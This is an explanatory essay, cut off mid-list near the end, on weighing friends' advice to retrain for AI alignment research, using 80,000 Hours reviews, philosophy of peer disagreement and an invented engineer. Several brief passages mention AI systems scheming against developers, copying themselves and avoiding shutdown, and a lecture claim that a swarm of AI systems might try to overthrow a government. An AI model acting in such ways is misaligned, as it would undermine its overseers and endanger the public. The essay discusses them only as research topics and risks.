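# Deciding whether to work on AI alignment when trusted peers recommend it

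## The decision and the terms it needs

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. Scientists and engineers do this work at AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits. Many people who worry about advanced AI consider it one of the most useful careers for anyone with the right skills, and they recommend it to their friends. Someone who shares that worry and hears this advice from most of the friends they respect has to decide whether to follow it. Retraining can take several years and usually means turning down another opportunity.

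### What alignment researchers do

*AI safety technical research* is a useful guide to the jobs. It is a career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want to do good through their work. The review also includes research on preventing misuse, so its scope is slightly wider than alignment. Parts of it date from 2022 and 2023. It places the work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical.

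Empirical researchers experiment on existing AI models. A team thinks of a way a model might be unsafe, builds and runs a test for it, and tries out remedies. Some teams work on interpretability, which means studying why a model does what it does and explaining it in terms a person can understand. Others work on control, which means finding ways to stop a powerful system from causing harm even if it is unsafe. Others deliberately create a deceptive model so that they have a known example to study.

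People doing this kind of work spend most of the week on programming and machine-learning engineering. That part of the description has probably aged the most. In a May interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, said AI systems are very good at software tasks that take several hours, and argued that engineers who review AI-written code are busier and more valuable than before. An empirical researcher today likely writes less code by hand than the review implies and spends more time checking AI-written code.

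Theoretical researchers reason about systems that don't exist yet. They look for properties that a safe learning algorithm should have, then try to design algorithms with those properties, or ways of checking whether a given system has them. Many spend much of their time proving theorems or building new mathematical frameworks. There are fewer of these jobs, and most of the junior ones are probably in universities.

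Day-to-day work depends as much on seniority as on the kind of research. Research leads propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, while research contributors carry the projects out. Leads program less and rely more on research taste, a sense of which questions are worth the effort, and the vast majority have a PhD. Contributors to empirical research need to be very good programmers, and many have the job title of engineer. 80,000 Hours thinks lead roles probably do more good in general, but that personal fit matters more than the choice of role.

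Alignment researchers disagree so strongly about which approaches will help that almost anyone in the field can find a colleague who considers their project useless. So "work on alignment" can mean quite different jobs, and a friend who recommends it may have only one of them in mind.

### What friends may mean instead

Often the friend means AI safety work, the wider set of jobs meant to reduce harm from AI. It includes alignment research, engineering, policy, security, operations and communication. Most people in AI safety are probably not alignment researchers. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, and 80,000 Hours elsewhere puts the total working to reduce risks from AI at somewhat under 10,000, though both figures are guesses.

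There are also vacancies outside research. Todd told Qureshi that when 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations it considers effective about their hiring, many said their biggest shortage was in operations, which includes management, accounting, recruitment and finding an office. He named communications as another large gap, and saw a huge need for people in policy and government. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety*, which reviews careers in training people and creating infrastructure for the field, says some of the most promising posts are hard to fill because many people who could do this work choose direct work instead. If that is right, advice that sends everyone towards research contributes to the shortage.

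An easy way to find out which version a friend means is to ask whether they would give the same advice if the job were security engineering or running a research group's office. If so, they are recommending AI safety work in general and haven't yet made a case for retraining as a researcher.

### How the advice became common

80,000 Hours is an obvious place to look for the origin of friends' opinions, though not every opinion can be traced. As Todd recounts in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, the organisation first concentrated on global health, and it was recommending work on pandemics long before COVID-19 and on AI risk long before ChatGPT. It has put AI at the top of its list of problems since 2016. For most of that time, its main article on AI was about one danger, that powerful AI might develop goals at odds with human interests. It didn't widen the list to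 cover more of the problems AI could cause until June 2025, in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*. Anyone who absorbed the advice before then learned that helping with AI mostly meant alignment, and may still be passing that on.

The 80,000 Hours homepage, *We'll help you find a role that shapes the future*, mentions advising calls with more than five thousand people and a mailing list of over 500,000. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) also reported that a 2024 survey of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, had again found it a major factor in people getting involved. These are the organisation's own accounts of its reach, and they can't show where any particular group of friends got its views. But they make it likely that some of the friends got their views from 80,000 Hours,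 in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the view independently.

In April 2025 the organisation went further and decided to put its active effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people can. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons: AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, laws and norms around it are not yet fixed, and the organisation believed it could help more people act while that remains true. The announcement originally referred to AGI arriving by 2030. In early 2026 the organisation changed this to "within the next decade" because it had come to think arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely than arrival by 2030.

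80,000 Hours admitted that the change had drawbacks and called it a bet that might not pay off. It would publish almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI and do little or no research on careers outside AI, though its older material would stay online. One critic objected that the organisation was in effect declaring the analysis finished. Arden Koehler replied for the organisation that any strategy needs some nearer target to stand in for "doing the most good", and that only the target had changed. That is a fair defence of the strategy, but it doesn't help someone weighing AI against another cause, because most of the new research now covers only AI. 80,000 Hours warns that its views on problems unrelated to AI are unlikely to stay current.

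In the same announcement, the organisation says it still doesn't think that everyone trying to maximise the good they do should work on AI. This point tends to matter more to individuals than to strategists. The organisation gives three reasons in the FAQ to its list of problems. People differ in their skills and in the openings they find. As more people join a field, the best opportunities are taken and later arrivals add less. A group also learns when some of its members explore other areas.

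### How strong the advice is in late 2026

The general advice has become more urgent. By May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) considered the dangers of advanced AI the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". On its homepage that August, it said readers who want a high-impact career "should urgently consider working on making AI go well". In the autumn it publicised lectures by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher and former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He argued that a swarm of AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as the following year, and could succeed.

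80,000 Hours recommends more than alignment work, though. Its posts from the same months promote careers in national security, in campaigning against and investigating AI companies, in founding organisations to evaluate AI models independently, and in building hardware that could verify a treaty between the US and China. It rates technical research "Recommended", saying it may be the best way to have a social impact for someone well suited to it. Its introductory guide, *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*, similarly says that helping with AGI is probably the highest-impact thing open to a person who is able to help, but that most of the jobs aren't technical and not everyone should do it.

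80,000 Hours thinks most people in its audience should seriously consider working on AI, and that research is an excellent choice for those it suits. So a friend who says "80,000 Hours thinks you should do alignment research" has overstated its position.

### Three claims in one sentence

"You should work on alignment" contains three separate claims:

1. The problem matters most: misaligned AI is more important to work on than the alternatives.
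2. The field needs more people, so one more would make a real difference.
3. You in particular would be good at it.

Someone can have excellent grounds for one of these and none for another. A friend who has read about AI risk for years may be able to judge the problem well but have no idea whether the listener could do research. A former manager might be in the opposite position.

One of the claims can also be true while another is false. 80,000 Hours describes technical safety research as neglected and in strong need of skilled people, but also says that jobs are hard to get because there are too few managers. It suggests that a person may have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that suits them better, enough to justify choosing a less pressing problem. That figure is a rough judgement, and the introductory guide says "at least 10x", but with either number, suitability matters far too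 much to take the third claim on trust.

### Mara, and the vocabulary

Mara and all the numbers about her are invented. She is 30 and has spent five years as a backend engineer, writing server software. She has an offer to write software for pandemic surveillance, which means monitoring for new outbreaks. She has asked ten friends whose judgement she trusts. Eight tell her to retrain for alignment research, and two advise against it.

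Mara's alternative, engineered pandemics, is third on 80,000 Hours' list of pressing problems, behind power-seeking AI and extreme concentration of power. Todd told Qureshi that reducing pandemic risk mainly takes company-building and engineering skills. 80,000 Hours estimates that extra work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as extra work on many familiar causes, such as education in rich countries. A gap that size would settle most decisions by itself, but Mara would be moving between two problems near the top of the list, so the other two claims matter more for her than they would for someone leaving an ordinary job.

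The research job closest to her experience is empirical contributor. 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for these jobs right away, even without a background in machine learning. Parts of its page are several years old, so she should compare it with current job adverts before relying on it. If the advice still holds, she may need less retraining than her friends suppose.

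Six terms make her position easier to describe. The first four concern what she believes, and how much of it she takes from others.

**Deference** is holding a belief, or acting on it, because someone else holds it. If Mara turns down the surveillance job because eight friends think she should, she is deferring to them.

Her **independent impression** is what she would believe for her own reasons, setting aside what others conclude. She can include a friend's argument once she has examined it and found it good, but she can't count the fact that it convinced the friend as a reason.

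Her **all-things-considered view** is what she believes after also giving weight to what others conclude. She might find the case for alignment research unconvincing on her own reading but still think it is more likely right than wrong, given who disagrees with her. She can honestly hold both views, provided she tells people which one she is reporting.

A **crux** is a question whose answer, if it changed, would change the decision. If Mara would take the surveillance job no matter how soon AGI arrives, the arrival date isn't a crux for her, even if her friends argue about it.

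The remaining two terms are about how well she would do the work.

**Personal fit** is how well someone can expect to perform in a role compared with the typical person in it, written as a multiplier. A fit of 2 means twice the typical contribution.

When a group divides up a limited set of roles, a person's **comparative advantage** is the role in which she gives up least, relative to the other candidates. This may not be the role she fits best. Mara might be somewhat better at research than at security engineering and still belong in security, if the other candidates are good at research but very bad at security.

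She starts with the count of eight to two, because examining it takes almost no effort and she learns how much she still has to check. Next she breaks "should I retrain?" into questions small enough to check. She looks into how serious the problem is, how much time is left to work on it, and whether one more researcher would help or do harm. Then she tests her own fit by trying some of the work. After that she considers the other people getting the same advice, since they can't all be the best person for the same job. Finally, she makes her choice and treats it as a trial she can stop.

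## How much weight the peers' agreement deserves

Mara has read little about alignment so far, so her ten friends' opinions are most of the evidence she has. How much weight their eight-to-two split deserves depends on how well each friend can judge the question and how many of them reached their answers independently.

In this invented example, a naive count treats the advice of each of Mara's friends as a vote on the claim that extra alignment work is highly valuable. The claim starts at even odds, or 50%, and each vote counts 2 to 1. This means a friend is twice as likely to recommend the work if the claim is true as if it's false, and twice as likely to advise against it if the claim is false as if it's true. If the friends judged independently, the votes multiply. Eight in favour give odds of 256 to 1, and two against divide that by four, leaving 64 to 1, or about 98%.

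That is far too confident, because Mara would be treating a contested question about future technology as nearly settled after ten conversations. Most of the error comes from treating the peers' opinions as independent. The calculation also depends on the assumption that other people's conclusions should affect hers, and philosophers disagree about how much they should.

### The case for deferring

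*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that a person's own conviction should weigh no more than that of one other equally good judge. Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally reliable about trees and have told each other everything they noticed about a tree. Adam is still 80% sure that it's an oak, and Beatrice only 40%. An outsider who knew only those two numbers, and that the pair were equally reliable, would do best to say 60%. If they disagreed about ten thousand trees, the outsider would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by siding with either of them. Adam knows as much about their reliability as the outsider does, so Lewis thinks he should move to 60% too.

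Adam does better by sticking to the average, which seems perverse because he appears to be ignoring the leaves he has looked at. Lewis answers that the average already takes account of them, because they are what got Adam to 80%. If Adam moved the average back towards his own view because of the leaves, he would be counting them twice.

Averaging the guesses of more judges reduces the error further. As long as their errors are independent, the average of ten guesses has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. Where specialists exist, Lewis thinks most people should simply adopt the specialists' view, because a layperson's opinion usually adds nothing to it, just as a sundial adds nothing for someone who can read an atomic clock.

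*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends the equal-weight view, that people should give the opinion of someone they consider an equally good judge the same weight as their own. Elga imagines two friends who repeatedly disagree about which horse won a race. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right about the first race, she could be equally confident about each later one. She would then become nearly certain that she was the better judge without ever learning a result, just by counting their disagreements. Elga calls that absurd and concludes that she should have stayed at 50%.

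The equal-weight view sometimes allows a person to keep her answer when a peer disagrees. Elga takes an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which two friends divide a modest restaurant bill and one calculates each share as $28 while the other calculates $280. The friend who got $28 can keep her answer because, before doing the sum, she would have expected to be right in any disagreement where the other answer struck her as insane. The weight she gives each answer depends on how reliable she would have expected each of them to be in those circumstances, setting aside her reasoning about the disputed question.

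For each friend, Mara can ask who she would have expected to be right if she and the friend had disagreed about AI risk before she looked into it. A friend who is a superb engineer but has never read about AI risk may be no better a judge of it than she is.

### The case for trusting one's own reading

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal-weight view. He counts Elga as an open supporter of it and considers Christensen quite sympathetic to splitting the difference. He agrees with them that if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, nobody should favour a reading because it came from their own thermometer. But people who disagree about an argument can usually examine the argument itself as well as each other's verdicts.

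Kelly objects that the equal-weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant once peers know each other's opinions. Suppose two people both misread the evidence badly. If they average their opinions, the equal-weight view counts the result as reasonable only because it is the average. If one person read the evidence correctly and the other didn't, the view still requires the same concession from both. Kelly's alternative, the total-evidence view, is that a reasonable belief depends on all of a person's evidence, including both the original evidence and what other people concluded from it.

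Kelly also points out that the same evidence may justify more than one level of confidence. Suppose one person is 70% confident and another slightly less, and each thinks the other's number is reasonable. It's hard to see why either would have to change their mind. Kelly thinks that to insist they must, a defender of equal weight has to hold that any body of evidence justifies exactly one level of confidence. He finds that hard to believe when confidence comes in fine degrees.

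Elga had already answered an earlier version of Kelly's position, which held that a person who read the evidence correctly may keep her view when peers disagree. He replies that even if she did judge better, comparing her verdict with theirs gives her no evidence that she did. This is a good reply to someone who wants to ignore her peers altogether, but it is a weaker objection to the total-evidence view, which already gives peers' opinions some weight.

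Kelly and Elga's dispute makes little difference to Mara yet. She hasn't studied the arguments carefully herself, so both would have her rely on other people for now. Their advice would differ only once she had worked through the main arguments and found them weaker or stronger than her friends do. Even then, Lewis would warn her not to give her own conclusion much weight. He says that if experts who have spent years on a subject still disagree, the side someone takes after a few months of study is almost no evidence of who is right, either for an outsider or for that person.

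He similarly asks people who dismiss the experts as biased, "How are you better?" An amateur economist may share the professionals' ideological bias and lack their knowledge. Someone who thinks AI safety researchers have talked themselves into their fears has to explain why she is less prone to that herself.

The weakest point in any policy of deferring, as Lewis admits, is the choice of whom to defer to. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would have said that no vastly more powerful bomb was coming, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said that one was. Anyone deciding which group to believe has to know something about the subject, and so is no longer simply deferring. Lewis suggests checking whether the two groups have talked and, if so, which way opinion moved, or checking what a third party with access to both decided to do.

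Lewis concedes that most epistemologists, the philosophers who study belief, reject views as deferential as his, so by his own rule he should probably give up his view. He exempts beliefs about deference itself, though he calls this exception inelegant.

### Why ten friends can amount to fewer than two opinions

Lewis and Elga both base their arithmetic on the condition that the members of a crowd judge independently. Elga accepts that the opinions of 99 people whom someone counts as peers should far outweigh her own, provided that each of them assessed the question separately. Mara's friends could fail to meet that condition in several ways.

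Mara's friends may share a source. Lewis returns to Adam and Beatrice to show how this distorts an average. Beatrice hears Adam's 80% and moves from 40% to 60%. Charlie, who also thinks 40%, then averages the three numbers he can see, 80, 60 and 40, and gets 60%. The three people's own judgements were 80, 40 and 40, which average 53%. Charlie's average counts Adam's judgement one and a half times, even though nobody did anything foolish. If several of Mara's friends took their view from the same 80,000 Hours article, counting each friend separately would count its author's judgement several times.

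Mara also chose her friends, and probably chose them partly for agreeing with her. Elga makes this point while defending equal weight against the objection that it would leave people with no convictions. He describes Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of politics. Ann thinks Beth is clever and honest but wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion and doesn't count her as a peer on that question. The people someone counts as peers on a controversial subject tend to share her views on related subjects, so they often agree with her on this one too. Ann can therefore keep her convictions, but agreement among her peers is weaker evidence that she is right. If Mara respects people partly because they take strange risks seriously, she could have predicted that most of them would worry about AI.

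The remaining problem, which economists call an information cascade, can arise even among careful, honest people who are strangers to each other. Suppose that each friend looks into alignment privately and gets the right answer two times in three, which is the 2 to 1 from Mara's sum. They then give their advice one at a time, and each has heard the earlier advice but not the reasons for it.

1. The first friend has only her own research to go on. It favours retraining, and she says so.
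2. The second friend's research also favours retraining, and he says so. (If it had pointed the other way, the two opinions would have cancelled out, and we can suppose he would have gone with his own.)
3. The third friend's research points against retraining. But she has heard two people recommend it, and two opinions outweigh one, so she recommends it as well. She is right to, given what she knows.
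4. The fourth friend can work out that the third would have said the same thing whatever she had found. So he too has just two real opinions to go on, and they outweigh his own.

Everyone after that is in the fourth friend's position. A thousand people could now recommend retraining, and their advice would still rest on two people's research. Two opinions, each with 2 to 1 odds of being right, combine to give odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. So in this simple model, a unanimous crowd is wrong one time in five. A single outsider whose judgement was worth more than 4 to 1 would be enough to outweigh the whole crowd.

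Neel Nanda, then a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes a looser version in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*. In his example, he works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob wouldn't follow Alice alone, but he sees that both she and Nanda believe in it and joins in, and then Charlie sees three believers. Nanda gives this as a main reason for keeping the beliefs he reaches through his own reasoning separate from those he holds after listening to others.

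Mara's friends can't be in a perfect cascade, because two of them dissent. It is hard to dissent when most of the group agrees, so those two may well have reasons of their own, and she should hear them out at length, though both could have got their doubts from the same sceptic.

A single number can stand in for all this overlap. Treat each friend's opinion as a measurement of the truth with some error, where the errors follow a normal distribution (the usual bell curve) and are all the same typical size. Let r be the correlation between any two friends' errors, so that 0 means independent mistakes and 1 means identical ones. It has to be the errors, since good judges will agree simply because they are both right. The average of n such opinions is exactly as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

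effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten friends and an invented correlation, r, of 0.6, the effective number of independent opinions is 10 / 6.4, or 1.56. Asking more people barely raises this number, because it never goes above 1/r, which here is 1.67.

Mara corrects her sum by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by 1.56/10, which is the same as raising 64 to the power 0.156. This gives odds of about 1.9 to 1, or a probability of 66%. The table shows the result for other correlations, which are also invented.

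| Correlation between friends' errors | Effective number of opinions | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |

A correlation of just 0.1, which Mara would never notice, already cuts ten opinions to about five.

The scaling is exact for equally correlated normal measurements but rough for votes, because a yes or no hides how sure each friend is and real groups aren't evenly correlated. Five friends may be copying one blogger whom the other five have never heard of. So if Mara can trace where the opinions came from, she should count sources instead of using the formula. If all eight supporters relied on the same two people, and the two sceptics had each worked it out alone, she would have two sources on each side and be back at even odds. Until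 she knows more, 66% is a sensible working figure, though it doesn't measure whether she would be any good at the work.

### How closed the AI safety community is

There is reason to expect a lot of overlap in this field. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer, describes a community whose members fund, train, hire, live with and date one another, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. It reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. Donors from the same circle pay for much of the training of new researchers. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving and from 80,000 Hours. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so it partly belongs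 to the circle it criticises.

Alignment research also gets little outside review. Many researchers publish first on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the audience already shares their assumptions. When David Krueger, a professor of AI, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't submit to ordinary machine-learning venues, a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Transformer also quotes a group of researchers who compare studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago. They say that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the scheming papers, and they worry about groupthink. They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

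Enthusiasm for particular kinds of research can spread the same way. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering what happens inside a model) came from the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic funders. If he is right, a friend who recommends that specialism is passing on a fashionable opinion. But Hendrycks has his own view of which research matters, so his account is one side of an argument.

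Closeness among peers helps them share results and hire quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is far too slow for him.

None of this shows that the community is wrong about AI. A small group that noticed a real danger early would look much the same from outside, including the shared houses. But agreement inside the group is weaker evidence than the number of people suggests, and agreement from outside is worth more. Lewis's test of which way opinion moved helps somewhat here. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought alignment was "very fringe". Now it's a very popular subject in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years.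 This shift is modest support, because some of it must come from people changing their minds after looking at the arguments, but some surely comes from students going where the jobs and supervisors are.

### What each friend is in a position to know

How much a friend's opinion should count also depends on which of the three claims it is about. On the problem itself, the friends who have followed AI for years are the most likely to have read the same things, and nobody has had much chance to find out whether they're right. Nanda suggests asking how much feedback people get from the world before deferring to them. Mathematicians find out when a proof fails, but moral philosophers may never find out that a theory is mistaken, and untested predictions about AI are closer to the philosophers' case. A friend's great confidence in such predictions is therefore weak evidence that they're right.

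People who hire, fund or supervise researchers are best placed to judge whether the field needs more people. A research lead who has just turned away a hundred good applicants has evidence about this that a well-read friend lacks. But such evidence quickly becomes outdated, and a researcher who joined three years ago may be describing a job market that has since changed.

Mara's former managers and colleagues have the best evidence about Mara herself, even if they've never heard of alignment. Their opinions are probably more independent too, because each has seen her do different things. But they have watched her write server software, and can only guess how she'd cope with an experiment that fails for two months. Nobody knows better than Mara which kind of work she enjoys, and Lewis makes an exception to modesty for a person's own tastes and circumstances.

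She can find out how much a friend's vote is worth by asking four questions:

- **How do you know?** *Tools for deferring gracefully* has a useful list of signs that someone is relying on others without noticing. One is that they can't easily recall the argument for their view, or picture what the world would look like if it were false. That's no disgrace, but it means the evidence is elsewhere.
- **Whom do you rely on?** Two friends who name the same person are closer to one vote than two. If a friend is deferring, it's also worth asking what would make them stop trusting that person.
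- **When did you last check?** AI changes fast, and advice about hiring or training may be older than it sounds.
- **Who disagrees with you, and why?** Someone who can state the best objection has probably tested their opinion. Someone who can't think of a serious critic may never have met one.

Mara should ask these questions privately, and before she tells anyone how many peers agree, or she'll start a small cascade herself. Nanda has a technique that works well with researchers. He repeats the person's view back in his own words and asks what he got wrong, since correcting a mistake is easier than explaining a position from scratch. Two researchers may turn out to recommend the same job for incompatible reasons, which makes their agreement harder to interpret.

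*Tools for deferring gracefully* describes newcomers to the field going round workshops asking established experts what was important and what they should work on. Its author has mentored many such newcomers and never found a way to make them see that they were copying a consensus. Some of Mara's friends may have been at those workshops, so their agreement may partly repeat that consensus.

### Which belief to act on

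After these conversations, Mara's independent impression and her all-things-considered view may favour different choices. In *Independent impressions*, MichaelA (2021) recommends saying which of the two one is reporting, and basing decisions on the all-things-considered view. For example, his own independent impression is that a permanent dystopia may well be more likely than human extinction and deserves more attention than it gets. Few people who have thought hard about such risks agree, so he moves somewhat towards their view when he decides what to work on.

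A commenter called xccf objected that if everyone acts on roughly the same blended view, they will all choose whatever that view ranks first. If people acted on their independent impressions, their careers would be distributed roughly as their opinions are. The commenter added that people understand their own reasons better than borrowed ones, and work harder when they act on their own. Someone who acts on another person's view may do a job that the other person would have called useless.

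MichaelA accepted the points about understanding and motivation. He was less convinced about crowding, because people's skills differ much more than their money does. Even if Alice thinks X matters most and Bob cares about Y, Alice may be the right person to work on Y and Bob on X. A community can also share a view that acknowledges uncertainty and spread its people across problems accordingly. xccf replied that this only works if someone can see where everyone is already working. MichaelA's argument doesn't address that problem, which becomes pressing when eight friends give everyone the same advice.

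Deference can also slow a group down. A commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow one after another. Each person blended what they saw with the average guess so far, and the more they relied on the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. The simulation is unpublished, but the result makes sense, since early mistakes stay in the average for longer. Lewis agrees that a community in which everyone deferred would stagnate. He suggests that people investigate and argue from their own impressions, but make decisions using a view that also takes account of other people's opinions. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks he should search for the truth independently of the consensus but carry out the consensus policy if someone made him dictator.

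That division suits Mara's case. Choosing a career is a decision, so her friends' views should count, at their discounted weight. When someone asks her for advice, she should give her own impression and say how little she has read. Otherwise she'll pass on her friends' views as if they were her own.

She doesn't need to settle every question before she starts. Nanda came into the field hearing that he had to form his own view of AI safety. He took this to mean that he must work out alone, before he graduated, whether the problem was real and which research would help most. The pressure nearly made him give up. Taking a year out for three research internships in a row helped, as did knowing that he could go back to finance if they went badly. By the end he had several offers and chose Anthropic without being sure it was the best of them. His views became clearer through the work and through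 talking to colleagues, though he says some large gaps remained. He still makes big decisions mainly by deferring to others, because he expects that to be more accurate.

Nanda thinks that truth is a fairly weak reason for most people to form their own view. He considers motivation the strongest reason, followed by doing better research. Someone who runs an office or writes software for a research team can do excellent work while trusting another person's judgement about why it matters. A researcher has to make dozens of small choices a week, and other people's conclusions don't help much with those. But even for researchers, he recommends temporarily taking a view on faith. If ten good researchers all believe different things, someone might be right to give each view a 10% chance of being correct, yet get far more done by picking one and working as if it were true.

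Deferring also helps people learn, at least at the start and in fields with settled methods. A beginner in chemistry does well to assume the textbook is right and work on understanding why. Alignment researchers don't agree on what counts as progress, so Mara can't expect deferring to work as well for her. After the first few weeks, she'll probably learn more by making her own prediction or running her own small experiment and seeing where it fails.

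The more serious mistakes come from deferring to advice whose conditions were dropped as it was passed along. Suppose an organisation writes that the field is short of people with particular skills. By the time this reaches Mara, it has become "they're desperate for people like you", and she turns down the surveillance job, applies for half a dozen research posts and waits. A few friendly remarks from senior researchers make her think an offer is close. A year later she has no job and no new skills that an ordinary employer would pay for. Nobody lied to her, but the original advice may have been written for a recent graduate with savings and no dependants, and she never went back to read it. Before she acts on anything the eight friends say about the field or her chances, she should find the original advice and check whether it was meant for someone in her position.

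## Breaking the decision into questions that can be checked

After allowing for how much her friends' opinions overlap, Mara puts the chance that extra alignment work is highly valuable at 66%. That doesn't settle whether she should retrain, which is too big a question to look up or test, and even a year of reading about AI might not bring her any closer to an answer.

She needs smaller questions that are cruxes, meaning that their answers could change what she does. To test a question, she can imagine each possible answer and ask what she would do next. If she'd do the same thing every time, she can leave the question alone, however interesting it is.

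### Finding a crux with a friend

Most people find it hard to say what would change their own mind, and a friend who disagrees can help. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique for this called double crux. Two people who disagree about a statement look for a second statement they also disagree about, where either person would change their mind about the first if they changed their mind about the second. CFAR's example is school uniforms. One person supports them because she thinks they hide the difference between rich and poor pupils, and the other opposes them because he thinks they don't. If each would switch sides on learning they were wrong about that, they can stop arguing about uniforms in general and check whether uniforms hide the difference.

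Mara tries it with one of the eight friends who recommend alignment. Call her Ines (she and the conversation are invented). They follow the five steps in CFAR's handbook:

1. They find a disagreement. Ines thinks Mara should retrain, and Mara is leaning towards the surveillance job.
2. They make it specific. "Mara should work on AI" becomes "Mara should turn down the surveillance offer and retrain as an empirical researcher". CFAR recommends arguing about actions where possible, and using numbers instead of words such as "likely".
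3. Each writes down, alone, what would change her mind. Then they compare lists.
4. Each imagines that the answer has arrived and notices whether she would really switch.
5. They repeat the process on whatever they have found, until they reach something they can look up or test.

The second step matters more than it seems. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of that handbook, retells a story about CIA analysts in the 1950s who all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. Some of them turned out to mean a 20% chance and others as much as 80%.

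Mara and Ines compare lists. Both have asked whether Mara would be any good at alignment work. "Suppose I did a small research project," Mara says, "and someone who hires researchers thought it was poor. Would you still want me to retrain?" Ines says no, she'd tell her to take the surveillance job. "And if they liked it, I'd turn the job down," says Mara. "What about when AGI arrives? You've sent me four articles on that." Ines admits that she finds the articles interesting but would give the same advice if AGI were twenty years away.

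They still disagree about how good Mara would be, but they now agree on what should follow from the answer. Sabien counts this as success because both of them accept the same if-then statements. Mara should still take the fourth step seriously. If she pictures a glowing review of her project and finds she would still hesitate, perhaps because of money, then money is also a crux that she left off her list.

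Sabien says that nobody has formally studied the technique, and Lewis, who defended deference, argues well against it in *Contra double crux* (2017). He says that reasonable people seldom disagree because of a single consideration. His own doubts about God rest on many arguments, and he would still be fairly sceptical if he lost any one of them. He thinks good philosophers do better with a looser method. Each person names the considerations that most influence their view, and they discuss the one most likely to shift somebody's confidence first, then go on to the next when progress slows. He adds that it is often best to stop and read a book.

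Someone who taught double crux at workshops replied that single cruxes turn up more often than Lewis expects, especially when two people with similar goals disagree about what to do. That describes Mara and Ines quite well. The teacher also agreed that a crux is useful even if only one person has it. Since Mara has to make the choice, her own cruxes matter more than her friend's, and Lewis's looser method would work just as well for finding them.

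Sometimes neither person knows enough to settle a crux. A commenter on Sabien's chapter described people with no medical training who tried to use double crux to decide whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They searched through their existing beliefs when they should have opened a textbook. If Mara and Ines are guessing what research groups look for when they hire, they should ask one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (March 2024) is the nearest thing to a measured test of crux-finding. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were very worried about AI worked with 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The worried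 group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants gave reasons for these changes that were unrelated to the project.

One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By the participants' estimates, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Questions on topics that people often argue about, including AI's near-term effect on the economy, would close even less. So Mara can't assume that the subjects her friends talk about most should decide her career.

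She also doesn't need to agree with anyone about the probability of disaster, because people with very different forecasts can still want the same response. One sceptic in the study thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance.

### An argument written out link by link

Mara can also look for cruxes by writing out a whole argument and marking its weak points. Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, did this in a talk to students at Stanford in January 2020. At 15 he had found a short argument convincing: powerful AI would transform the world, nobody knew how to make it safe, so some people should work on that. He later noticed how much it left out. For example, if AI were 500 years away and some other upheaval only 20, working on AI safety now would make no sense. He advised the students to write down every step, even the ones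 they believed only because other people seemed smart.

His own argument had five links. He gave his confidence in each, assuming that the ones before it held.

1. AGI would be a very big deal if it arrived in a world like today's (95%). His main reservation was the price. A machine that does an average person's thinking for $500,000 an hour changes very little, but at $10 an hour it changes almost everything.
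2. AGI could plausibly arrive within 50 years, and before anything else that would upset everyone's plans (60%). Of the things that might come first, he thought biological risks were the most likely.
3. Researchers can do some good by thinking ahead (70%). People usually solve problems of this kind when they reach them, and nobody has to campaign for Mars missions to carry enough food. But Shlegeris pointed out that researchers couldn't yet solve even simplified versions of alignment, and that software is much easier to secure if its designers think about security from the start.
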